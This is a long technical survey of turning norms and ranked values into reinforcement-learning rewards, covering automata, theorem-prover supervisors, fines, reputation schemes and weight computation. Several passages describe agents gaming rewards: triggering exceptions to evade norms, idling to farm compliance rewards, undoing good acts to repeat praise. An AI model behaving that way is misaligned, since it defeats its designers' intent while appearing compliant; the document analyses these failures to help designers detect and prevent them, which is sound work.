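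Translating a formula into an automaton can also take a lot of computation. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although most norms use few temporal operators with little nesting and produce small automata. For large environments, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives each automaton's current state to a neural network as extra inputs instead of listing the combined states. The number of these inputs is the sum of the automata's sizes instead of their product.

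All this assumes that the labels are correct. If the robot's sensors miss a light knock against a pushchair, "bump" stays false and no automaton changes state. The 2026 paper says that assuming ready-made labels is a strong assumption for many real-world problems, and suggests that a separate system, such as object detection from images, could supply them.

### Judging actions with a theorem prover

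Neufeld's dissertation instead uses a module called the Normative Supervisor. At each step, it translates the agent's situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which further information can overturn a conclusion. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply. The supervisor can either remove non-compliant actions from the agent's options as the agent runs, choosing a lesser evil if none complies, or penalise breaches during training. In experiments with simple computer games, Neufeld found that both techniques were effective but flawed, and that they worked best together.

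The logic has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. A third kind, the defeater, only blocks a conclusion. For example, a permission to use the cycle lane during roadworks becomes a defeater that blocks the usual prohibition. A superiority relation specifies which of two conflicting rules takes priority, so "let the ambulance pass" can override "stop at the crossing".

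The logic also covers norms that define terms instead of regulating conduct. In Neufeld's example, accessing a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy, and violating privacy is forbidden. The prover can show that opening the file is a breach only by combining the two norms, and the proof also serves as an explanation. With violation specifications, the designer has to work out such consequences beforehand and write them into the formulas or labels. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes that reinforcement-learning researchers had rarely considered agents subject to a system of norms that includes such definitions.

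The prover takes more computing time than an automaton because it has to run each time the agent enters a new state during training, whereas an automaton only looks up its next move in a table. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analyses and improves the supervisor's techniques, but the restraining-bolt paper of the same year still describes the approach as computationally expensive and says that it neglects duties over time. The dissertation checks each state and action on its own and leaves out achievement obligations. What it calls a maintenance obligation, such as wearing a helmet whenever you cycle, is called a punctual obligation in the later papers. Such a check cannot detect that the robot has come home without reporting a collision unless the designer adds "unreported collision" to the state, which is the memory an automaton provides.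 The prover therefore suits a large body of interlocking rules about the present moment, while automata suit a smaller set of norms with deadlines.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's newer logic addresses another gap, between what an agent believes and what is true. If a van hides a pedestrian at the crossing, the robot believes it has no duty to stop. Driving on then complies with the norm given the robot's beliefs but breaches it given the facts. In their framework, the agent picks the decision with the smallest weighted total of breaches. Under certain conditions, the belief-based and fact-based standards agree, and existing optimisation software can find the best decision. They apply the framework to single decisions, not to a policy learned over many steps.

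In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), the supervisor weighs arguments from different stakeholders about whether a norm applies in the circumstances. The thesis also warns that in any method where norms have conditions or exceptions, an agent can learn to manipulate those conditions or exceptions. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a robot that may use the cycle lane when the pavement is blocked could block the pavement to use the lane, and its automata would record no breach.

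### Choosing norms by the values they promote

The methods so far take the list of norms as given, but the ranked values can help to choose it. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), a regulator starts with candidate norms and lists which pairs are incompatible, which are interchangeable and which norms generalise others. A set of norms is sound if it contains no such conflicts or redundancies, and the task is to find the best sound set.

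Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, work out how to score the candidates. For each value, every action gets two numbers between −1 and 1: p for how praiseworthy it is to perform and s for how praiseworthy it is to skip. The two may not have the same sign. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value by

(p − s) / 2

and a prohibition promotes it by the negative of that amount. A permission counts for a fraction of the obligation, which the regulator chooses. Each value also gets a relevance based on its rank. The lowest value gets 1, and every other value gets 1 plus the sum of those below it, so three ranked values get 4, 2 and 1. A norm's score is its promotion of each value times that value's relevance, added up.

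Their example uses the rubbish in the agent's path, with civility ranked above timeliness.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score (2 × civility + timeliness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up rubbish in its path | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all rubbish it sees | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick rubbish out of its path | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear program with yes-or-no variables selects the norms. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the regulator adopts norm i and 0 if not. The program maximises the total score of the adopted norms, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every incompatible or redundant pair. Here each candidate excludes the other two, so the program selects only the first.

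That answer departs from the ranking. Civility comes first and the second norm promotes it more, 0.5 against 0.4, so the second norm would win a lexicographic comparison regardless of the delay. The relevance numbers would preserve the ranking between two single norms if each norm either promoted a value fully or left it untouched, but with degrees of promotion they form an ordinary weighted sum. A designer who wants safety strictly first can therefore end up, before the robot starts learning, with norms that give up some safety for other values.

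The 2018 paper proves that finding the best set is NP-hard, but ordinary software works well in practice. Without values, the hardest cases took about 1.6 seconds for 500 norms and 280 seconds for 5,000. Adding values changed these times little.

The program depends on a complete list of conflicts. In the 2018 paper's airport example, society prefers free movement to safety, and one of the two solutions lets all passengers cross the border freely while requiring local passengers to fill in a form. These two norms conflict, but the example doesn't list them as incompatible. It lists free crossing as incompatible only with the duties on all passengers to register a passport and to fill in a form. Requiring locals to fill in the form should also lower the solution's total score, because it fully demotes free movement, the preferred value. The published solution makes sense only if the program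 counts the values a norm promotes and leaves out those it demotes.

The 2023 paper also applies the method to answers from the European Values Study, a large survey. Each candidate norm permits or prohibits either adoption by homosexual couples or divorce on justified grounds. The values are religion and permissiveness. Religion's relevance is the share of respondents who consider religion important, and permissiveness's relevance is the share who do not.

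| Country | Religion important | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Recommended norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Czech Republic | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |
| Albania | 72% | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |

Serramia and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and they acknowledge that the approach is inherently utilitarian and assumes that the values and candidate norms are already known. The Albanian result shows why the utilitarian basis matters, because the program treats respondents' disapproval of what other people do as a reason to forbid it, and no right to adopt or divorce prevents this. Someone with a deontic view would object that such rights should not depend on a total. A regulator can accommodate this objection by fixing a norm's variable at 1 or 0 beforehand and letting the linear program choose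 among the rest.

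## Turn values and norms into reward signals

A learning agent maximises a numerical reward, so the designer has to turn ranked values and checkable norms into numbers. The Barcelona group scores actions by how well they accord with a value. The Vienna group penalises breaches of norms, and HAVA scales the agent's ordinary reward by its record of compliance. Each choice affects what the agent learns, sometimes in ways the designer did not intend.

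### Score each action against each value

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir write their scale from −1 to 1 as an alignment function,

align(s, a, s′, V),

which scores, for value V, the transition in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Because the score can depend on the state the agent reaches, a designer can give the delivery robot −1 for driving on when this ends in a collision and 0 when it does not.

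The alignment of a whole path p is

align(p, V) = (1 − γ) × (align₀ + γ align₁ + γ² align₂ + …)

where align₀ is the score of the first transition, align₁ of the second, and so on. The sum in brackets is an ordinary discounted return with alignment scores in place of rewards. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the factor in front keeps the result between −1 and 1. A policy's alignment is the average over the paths it might produce, so it is always 1 − γ times the policy's expected return. Multiplying every return by the same positive number never changes which policy scores higher. The designer can therefore use the alignment scores for each value as one entry of the reward vector and apply existing multi-objective algorithms.

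The example is the firefighter world, where the values are professionalism and proximity. Under one policy, the agent assesses the situation, puts out the fire, and then brings out the four occupants.

| Steps | Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2–4 | Contain the fire | 0.8 each | 0.2 each |
| 5–8 | Evacuate one occupant | 0.9 each | 1 each |
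| | Alignment with γ = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| | Plain average of the eight scores | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The policy rescues everyone, but its alignment with proximity is only 0.12. With a discount factor of 0.7, the first rescue counts 24% as much as the opening action, and the last counts 8% as much. Researchers often choose a discount factor because it helps an algorithm learn, but here the choice is also a moral one because it determines how much a late rescue is worth compared with early planning.

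The alignment scores can leave out some harms. The policy with the highest alignment with proximity, 0.74, starts evacuating people immediately, while visibility is poor and the equipment isn't ready, and this injures the firefighter. Neither alignment function penalizes an injury unless it incapacitates the firefighter, so a fire service that cares about lesser injuries would have to add them to the scores.

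The example avoids a common mistake by scoring every action −1 once it becomes pointless, as evacuation does when the building is empty. Without this rule, an agent could keep collecting 0.8 per step for professionalism by containing a fire that was already out.

### Punish breaches and reward praiseworthy acts

An alignment function alone represents a forbidden action as one with a low score. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) represent the norms separately. They define a moral value as a set of norms that promote it, together with an evaluation function E that scores actions from −1 to 1. For the two to be consistent, a forbidden action must have a negative score and an obligatory action must have a score of at least 0.

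The ethical reward for an action is the sum of two parts:

R_N = −(number of norms the agent breaches)

R_E = max(0, E(action))

ethical reward = R_N + R_E

The agent breaks a norm by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done. A blameworthy but permitted action earns 0, because the group did not want to restrict the agent more than the norms do.

Only the second part can reward acts beyond duty, because the first can never rise above 0. Every policy that breaches no norm gets 0 from the first part, however much good the agent does, so the agent chooses among these policies by its own goal. With penalties alone, the delivery robot would yield at crossings but would not pull aside for the man with the mattress, since that takes time and no norm requires it. The designer could make pulling aside obligatory, but the robot would then be at fault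 whenever it drove on. R_E rewards helping without making every failure to help a breach.

The paper's test is a fuller version of the rubbish example. Two agents travel from home to work, and rubbish blocks the left agent's path. The right agent follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start. The left agent earns 20 when it is at its destination and −1 otherwise. A norm forbids throwing rubbish at the other agent, so doing that carries a penalty of 1. Putting the rubbish in the bin earns 1. Throwing it aside without hitting anyone is permitted and earns 0.

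Three policies are each best for some weight on the ethical reward, with the weight on the agent's own goal fixed at 1. The table gives their expected returns.

| Policy | Own goal | R_N | R_E | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the rubbish away regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never throw it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
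| Ethical: take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The ethical policy must beat its closest rival, so the weight w has to satisfy

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

which gives w > 7. (The next section explains the general method.) Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. Within 1,500 episodes, the agent's returns settled at those of the ethical policy, and it took the rubbish to the bin on its way to work. (In describing this run the paper prints the weight as 0.71 and the ethical return as 2.4, but its own calculations give 7.1 and 0.24. At 0.71 the unethical policy would have won.)

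An agent following the regimented policy fulfils its duties and does nothing more. The policy's R_E is half that of the ethical policy, which is consistent with an agent that uses the bin when the other agent is in the way and otherwise throws the rubbish aside. If the designer removed R_E, the regimented policy would beat the other two at any weight above about 6.5, and no weight would make the agent prefer the ethical policy.

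The proof that this reward works assumes that some policy both breaches no norm and earns as much praise as any policy can. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each of two people it helps, but can reach them only by crossing a forbidden cycle lane, which earns −1. Ignoring discounting, its ethical reward is 1 if it crosses and 0 if it stays put, so it breaks the norm. Raising the ethical weight doesn't help, because the weight multiplies both the praise and the penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik make a related objection to rewards in general, arguing that moral reasons come in different kinds and so should be more than numbers that one can always add up. A designer who wants duties to come first can put R_N and R_E in separate entries of the reward vector and rank R_N higher.

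### Why fines work better than payment for compliance

An agent may also earn the same praise repeatedly. The civility game has only one piece of rubbish, but a robot that could tip out the bin and refill it would collect a reward of 7.1 each time. The problem is worse when an agent earns a reward for compliance itself, because it usually complies by default.

This is why Neufeld and colleagues replaced the rewards in the original restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues with fines. A small case in their 2024 paper shows how payment goes wrong. A merchant earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant earns r for every step without a breach. From a dangerous area where bandits attack, it has three options:

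- It can obey the norm and take only ore to the market, which takes ten steps.
- It can take the same route and also cut and sell wood, which loses it r at one step.
- It can stay and keep trying to escape, which never works in this game. After 15 attempts the run ends and the merchant loses 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying beats cutting wood only if

r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14

The merchant gives up a reward of 50 for extracting the wood and another of 100 for selling it six steps later. But the third option collects r for five more steps than the first, so obeying beats staying only if r is below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. The expected returns cover two levels of payment and a case where the merchant earns nothing for compliance and pays a fine for cutting wood.

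| Policy | Earns 50 per compliant step | Earns 110 per compliant step | Pays 110 for the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and sell ore | 401 | 792 | 75 |
| Cut and sell wood as well | 436 | 787 | 71 |
| Stay with the bandits | 387 | 863 | −10 |

The merchant cuts wood with the lower payment and stays with the bandits with the higher one. It obeys the norm when breaches are fined. The fine also has to exceed 103.14, but it has no upper limit in this example, because a step without a breach earns nothing, so a longer run brings no advantage.

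Neufeld and colleagues call their version a normative restraining bolt, a set of pairs that each contain a violation specification and a fine. At every step, the merchant receives its ordinary reward minus the fines for any breaches the automata detect. After 5,000 training episodes under each set of norms, the merchant behaved as follows on a larger map.

| Norms | Fine | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
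| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, unload your goods | 5; 120 | Unloads in the first area, which it has to cross, and avoids the second |
| Don't cut wood, except when carrying none | 100, returned when the exception applies | Cuts wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The first case relies on the automata resetting after a breach, so that entering the second area brings a new fine of 5. The agent is also deterred because entering means giving up its goods or paying 120.

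The exception works only if the amount returned equals the fine. If the designer returned 120 for a fine of 100, the merchant would gain 20 every time it used the exception, and would therefore have an incentive to use it, not just permission. Neufeld and colleagues set the fines by trial and error and suggested computing them with the Barcelona group's methods.

Studies of imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, have found that rewards affect episode length in the same way. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), in every environment, agents that received only positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. In one environment, agents that received only negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often.

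A small reward for continuing can still help an agent learn. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker did best with a bonus of 1 for every step it stayed upright. Without a bonus, it struggled to discover how to walk at all. If the bonus is too large, the algorithm maximizes it at the expense of the other rewards.

Fines for breaches mostly avoid both problems, because most steps carry no fine. A maintenance obligation is an exception, since it brings a new fine at every step while the breach continues. A robot already speeding along the school street then has a reason to end its run as soon as it can.

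### Limit the actions and keep a reputation

The designs above add an ethical reward to the task reward, so the designer has to work out how large the ethical reward must be. *HAVA* instead proposes multiplying the task reward by the agent's reputation. It also divides norms into two groups. Legal and safety norms are mandatory, and the designer writes them as rules that list the permitted actions in each state. If the agent chooses any other action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one. Social norms are harder to write down, so a model learns them from records of human behaviour. The agent can breach these norms, but doing so lowers its reputation.

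Reputation is a number w between 0 and 1. At each step, the system measures the distance d between the agent's chosen action and the nearest one the norms allow, and converts it into a degree of compliance:

max(0, 1 − d/τ)

Here τ is the designer's tolerance. If τ is 1 km/h, driving 0.25 km/h too fast gives 0.75, and anything at least 1 km/h too fast gives 0. The system does this for the written rules and for the learned norms, and takes the lower result, δ. The new reputation is

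min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

A breach therefore lowers the agent's reputation at once, while good behaviour restores it slowly at first and then faster. The parameter α sets the speed of recovery. With α = 10, a reputation of 0 rises to 0.001, 0.012, 0.13 and then 1 over four compliant steps. With α = 0.1, full recovery takes 45 steps.

Finally, the system adjusts the task reward r. A positive reward becomes w × r, and a negative one becomes (2 − w) × r, so an agent with no reputation gets no reward for success and double the penalty for failure. The system also adds w to the state, which lets the agent learn that its past conduct affects its rewards.

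Multiplying task rewards by the agent's reputation avoids one problem with fixed fines. If the designer made every task reward ten times larger, a fixed fine might no longer deter the agent, but a damaged reputation would still reduce the larger rewards by the same proportion. However, the penalty for a breach depends on when the next reward is due, not on the harm the breach causes. If an agent breaches a norm long before its next large reward, its reputation can recover before it receives that reward.

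The first experiment demonstrates this on a 49-square grid with nine squares of lawn. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The written rules require it to stay on the grid, and a social norm requires it to stay off the lawn. The designers compared the returns of three routes for different values of α.

| α | Steps to recover | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Avoids the lawn |
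|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

The compliant route always returns 67 because the agent's reputation never falls along it. The designers therefore suggest lowering α only until the compliant route is best. They conclude that this route is optimal in this grid whenever α is 1.2 or less.

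That conclusion holds only among the three routes. At α = 5, the worst offender reaches the goal with a reputation of 0.26 and receives 26 instead of 100. If it first stepped back and forth between two squares off the lawn, its reputation would return to 1 and it would receive the full 100. By the paper's formulas, this adds two steps and brings its return to about 81, more than any route in that row. Even at α = 1, crossing the lawn and then waiting would return about 70, against 67 for the compliant route. Rewarding compliance kept the merchant among the bandits, and the prospect of a restored reputation can likewise make an agent waste time. With a lower α, waiting would reduce the return too much to be worthwhile.

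The second experiment uses a traffic simulator. A car has to cross a busy junction where a vehicle coming from the north has priority. Every two metres, the car earns a reward that grows with its speed. The written rules are the simulator's model of safe driving and a speed limit of 50 km/h. The social norms are speed ranges that a model learned from simulated human drivers. To see what each group of norms contributes, the designers ran ablations that left out one group at a time.

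| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Stop for the vehicle with priority |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | about 225 | Waits about as long as the humans |
| HAVA, α = 0.5 or 10 | about 200 | Breaches social norms more often |
| Written rules only | about 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | Accelerates like a human, then crosses without stopping |

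The ablations support keeping both groups of norms. The car with only written rules drove legally but aggressively. The car with only learned norms could also lose reputation, but it still ignored the other vehicle's priority because crossing immediately earned a higher reward. It also learned from the data to speed occasionally. Reputation alone therefore did not protect safety in this test, whereas the filter on actions did.

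The evidence that HAVA drives like a human is weaker. Its speeds differed from the human speeds by 0.8 km/h on average. A statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.42), but that does not prove the speeds are the same. The human drivers were also simulated, using the same driving model that supplied the safety rules. HAVA's designers acknowledge that it cannot tell antisocial behaviour from social behaviour if both are legal and both appear in the data.

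### Check the reward before and after training

A designer can find some mistakes in a reward function before training by choosing two runs whose ranking nobody would dispute and comparing their total rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. It compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

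A related test asks how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery, 0 for staying in the depot and −90 for injuring someone. It prefers to set out whenever the probability p of an injury satisfies

10(1 − p) − 90p > 0

which means any risk below 10%. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of them was written for a racing game. Of the 19 papers in the survey, 13 also rewarded habits of good driving instead of its results. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from someone driving erratically.

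*CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar check for rewards learned from images of robots at work. Before training, the designer uses the reward to score runs by the robot's initial policy. The check flags the reward if runs in which the robot handles the wrong object earn more, on average, than the runs they compete with. Training with the learned reward led to more of these mistakes than training with the true reward in the studies the check flagged, but not in the others.

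Such checks only cover situations the designer has thought of. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. She didn't have places with lava in mind, so the reward doesn't account for lava, and the robot later drives through it.

Exceptions to norms need a separate test. Alcaraz's thesis describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram makes itself late by waiting at a stop for more passengers, then speeds without breaching the norm as written. An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved properly in one of six small test cases. The most elaborate remedy in the thesis handled all six. It records whether the agent itself triggered the exception and, if so, counts later non-compliance against it, with some allowance for legitimate goals.

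The table lists the main errors and the behaviour to look for once the agent has trained.

| Error in the reward | Behaviour that reveals it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent earns something for every compliant step | It waits, circles or runs to the time limit | Fine breaches instead |
| Every step costs something | It ends the run early, even by failing | Charge only for breaches |
| A fine is too small | It breaches the norm whenever the gain is large enough | Compute the weight the fine needs |
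| Breaches cost something but good acts earn nothing | It keeps every norm and never helps anyone | Add a reward for praiseworthy acts |
| The agent can earn the same praise repeatedly | It undoes a good act in order to repeat it | Give a negative score to pointless repeats |
| Praise and fines go into one total | It breaks a norm to reach a praiseworthy act | Rank the two separately |
| The automaton does not reset after a breach | It keeps a norm until the first breach and then ignores it | Add a reset |
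| The agent can trigger an exception | It brings the exception about and then uses it | Record who caused the exception |
| Reputation recovers too fast | It breaches a norm, then waits before collecting its reward | Slow the recovery |
| The reward omits something that matters | It behaves well in training and does harm somewhere new | Add the missing entry and test in more varied places |
| The reward favours a habit over its result | It keeps to the habit where the habit does harm | Score the result |

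## Compute weights that make the ranking hold

Once every value has its own entry in the reward vector, the designer must choose the weights that combine the entries into one reward. If the weight on a high-ranked value is too small, the agent will sacrifice that value for a lower-ranked one. The Barcelona group computes the weights from a model of the environment.

### How large a weight has to be

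Suppose an agent has only two policies, and safety ranks above its own goal.

| Policy | Safety | Own goal | Score with weight w on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hasty | −1 | 10 | 10 − w |

The careful policy scores higher if 6 > 10 − w, so w must exceed 4. At exactly 4 the two policies tie, and a learning algorithm could settle on either. If a new shortcut raises the hasty policy's own-goal return from 10 to 20, the weight must exceed 14, even though people's view of safety hasn't changed. If the return stays at 10 but the loss of safety shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the weight must exceed 40.

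In each case the weight has to be larger than the gain in the agent's own goal divided by the loss of safety. If there are more policies, the designer computes this ratio for each alternative to the careful policy and sets the weight above the largest.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stated the ethical embedding problem for several ranked values in 2023. Each value i has a reward function Rᵢ, and one of these values is achievement, the agent's own goal. The task is to find weights w₁, …, wₙ, all positive, such that every policy with the highest expected return on

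w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

is an ethical policy. It has to be every such policy because the designer cannot control which of several tied policies a learner will find. The weights have to be positive because a value with weight zero would have no influence on the agent at all.

An ordinary learning algorithm can work with this combined reward because a policy's expected return on it equals the weighted sum of the policy's expected returns on the separate rewards.

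### Why sufficient weights exist

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that the problem has a solution in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They begin with two objectives, of which objective 2 ranks higher. Let π be a policy that is best under the ranking, and let V₁(π, s) and V₂(π, s) be its expected returns on the two objectives when the agent starts in state s. Objective 1 gets weight 1, and objective 2 gets

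w₂ = max { [V₁(ρ, s) − V₁(π, s)] / [V₂(π, s) − V₂(ρ, s)] } + ε

where the maximum covers every starting state s and every rival policy ρ that does worse than π on objective 2 from that state, and ε is any small positive number. The top of the fraction is what the rival gains on the lower objective, and the bottom is what it loses on the higher one. For the two policies above, the fraction is (10 − 6) / (0 − (−1)) = 4. Rivals that tie with π on objective 2 need no extra weight, since objective 1 then decides between them, as the ranking requires.

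The formula works only if the fraction has a largest value. It does when the agent always takes the same action in the same state, because the number of possible policies is then finite. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million. Policies that choose at random add infinitely many more, but the returns of each are an average of the returns of non-random ones, so they cannot require a larger weight.

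With infinitely many actions, there may be no sufficient weight. Suppose the delivery robot can pass a group of pedestrians at any speed v from 0 to 1. Its return is v on its own goal and −v² on safety. Under a strict ranking it should stand still. With weight w on safety, its score is

v − wv²

which is highest at v = 1/(2w). A weight of 100 slows the robot to 0.005, and a larger weight slows it further, but no weight stops it. If the robot can only choose speeds in steps of 0.1, any weight above 10 stops it. With steps of 0.01, the weight has to exceed 100.

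Some continuous choices don't cause this problem. If the loss of safety were v instead of v², any weight above 1 would stop the robot. The designer needs an upper limit on the ratio of gain to loss, which always exists in a finite environment but may not in an infinite one.

The same reasoning reconciles the theorem with the result that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues use an axiom called Safety First, under which any safe prospect is better than any prospect with a probability ε of catastrophe, however small ε is. No finite penalty for catastrophe can express this for every ε. But a finite environment has finitely many levels of risk, and the smallest step between them limits how large the penalty must be. The required penalty can still be impractically large. If an agent can gain 4 on its own goal by accepting an extra risk of one in a million,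 and a catastrophe scores −1, the weight on safety must exceed 4 million.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that there is in general no straightforward way to write such a task as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put a less important objective first. The theorem is compatible with this view because, although a sufficient reward exists, the designer can't write it down until they have worked out what the competing policies achieve.

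### From two objectives to many

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend their result to any number of objectives by induction. They set the top-ranked objective aside, assume that suitable weights exist for the others, and use those weights to merge the others into one reward. That leaves two objectives, the merged reward and the top-ranked one, and the formula above gives the last weight.

The printed proof omits a difficulty that arises in the delivery robot's crowded street. Queueing returns 4 on delivery, squeezing past returns 7 on delivery and −3 on comfort, and driving in the road returns 10 on delivery and −2 on safety. All other returns are 0. Suppose the ranking is safety, comfort, delivery. If safety is ignored, driving in the road is the best policy for any positive comfort weight, since it bothers no pedestrians and delivers the most. A comfort weight of 0.1 would therefore meet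 the proof's condition. But once a large safety weight has ruled out the road, squeezing past scores 7 − 0.3 = 6.7 and queueing scores 4, so the robot squeezes past even though queueing is the best policy under the ranking.

The theorem is still true, but its proof needs a small extra step. Before choosing the comfort weight w, the designer discards every policy that is not best on safety. Queueing then has to directly outscore squeezing past, so 4 > 7 − 3w, which means w must exceed 1. Discarding some actions from a finite environment leaves a finite environment, so the induction still works. The algorithm below doesn't have this problem, because it finds all the weights together.

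With a ranking, the designer no longer needs to assume that some policy does as well as possible on both norms and praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had connected this assumption in 2021 with the philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can". If no policy is best on everything, the agent gives up some of the lower-ranked value, and there is always a top-ranked policy as long as the number of policies is finite.

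Weighted sums cannot reproduce every way of comparing policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the present situation, cannot express most multi-objective tasks. Suppose one route scores 0 on safety and −3 on comfort, and another scores −3 on safety and 0 on comfort. A designer who wants to maximize the lower of the two expected scores would have the robot choose a route by coin toss, for an expected score of −1.5 on each value. No choice of weights ensures that the robot learns to do this. With equal weights, either route has the same total as the coin toss, so the robot may learn to take only one of them, and with unequal weights, one route has a higher total than the coin toss.

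### The algorithm

The group provides an algorithm for finding the weights, since checking a million policies one by one would be inefficient. The algorithm needs a model of the environment, including the probability of each next state, and takes three steps.

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive weights. These are the policies that are best under at least one choice of positive weights.
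2. Sort these policies lexicographically by the value system and take the first. This is the ethical policy, π\*.
3. Find weights under which π\* scores higher than every other policy on the list.

The first step uses an existing method, convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates one number for each state, its estimated return. The convex hull version keeps a set of return lists for each state and drops those that are not best under any weights. This is safe because the theorem implies that the best policy under any lexicographic order lies on the hull. The method also supplies the expected returns of the policies it keeps, so the second step only has to sort the policies by those returns.

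The third step is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. Write V(π) for the list of expected returns of policy π from the starting state, and w · V(π) for its weighted sum. The program is

minimise w · V(π\*)

subject to

w · V(π\*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on the list

wᵢ > 0 for every value i

w_a = 1

where w_a is the weight on achievement. Fixing it at 1 leaves the agent's own rewards as they were. It also sets the scale, since multiplying every weight by the same number would not change which policy is best.

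For the street with the ranking safety, comfort, delivery, π\* is queueing. Let ε be 0.3. The two rivals give the constraints

4 ≥ 7 − 3w_c + 0.3, so w_c ≥ 1.1

4 ≥ 10 − 2w_s + 0.3, so w_s ≥ 3.15

With weights of 3.15 on safety and 1.1 on comfort, queueing scores 4 and the other two policies score 3.7. A very small ε satisfies the theorem but leaves the policies almost tied, so a learner with imperfect estimates could easily confuse them. A designer may therefore want a larger margin than the theorem requires.

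The ranking safety, delivery, comfort changes the calculation in an instructive way. Now π\* is squeezing past, and it has to beat queueing:

7 − 3w_c ≥ 4 + 0.3, so w_c ≤ 0.9

Comfort now has a maximum weight instead of a minimum. If the designer raised the comfort weight to 2, the robot would queue, giving up some of its own goal for a lower-ranked value. So the designer can't just make every ethical weight very large when some value ranks below the agent's own goal. The minimum safety weight also depends on the comfort weight. It is 1.8 when the comfort weight is 0.1, and 3 when the comfort weight is 0.9.

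### What the linear program minimises

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the designer gives something up by rewarding the agent, so they minimise the total reward that the ethical policy earns. This keeps the weights small if good acts earn positive rewards. When the rewards include penalties, minimising the total may not keep the weights small, as three cases show.

In the first street example, the queueing robot incurs no penalties, so it scores 4 whatever the weights on safety and comfort. The linear program's objective is therefore the same for a safety weight of 3.15 as for one of 3,000. In the second example, the robot that squeezes past scores 7 − 3w_c. The program minimizes this score, so it sets the comfort weight w_c to 0.9, the largest value the constraints allow.

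The third case is worse. Even the best policy may have a negative return on the top-ranked value, as when the safest route through town still carries a small risk. Raising the safety weight then lowers that policy's score without ever breaking a constraint, because no rival is safer. The score has no minimum, and the program has no solution. A designer can avoid all three problems by minimising the sum of the weights instead. (It also helps to replace wᵢ > 0 with a small positive lower limit, because a linear program can approach a strict limit without ever reaching it.)

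The constraints cover only the states in which the agent may start. If there are several, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues repeat the constraints for each one and average the objective over them, weighted by the probability of starting in each. With |S₀| starting states and k policies on the list, there are |S₀| × (k − 1) constraints. Their 2021 algorithm was stricter and required the ethical policy to be optimal from every state. This difference matters in the group's own example.

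### A car that avoids pedestrians and bumps

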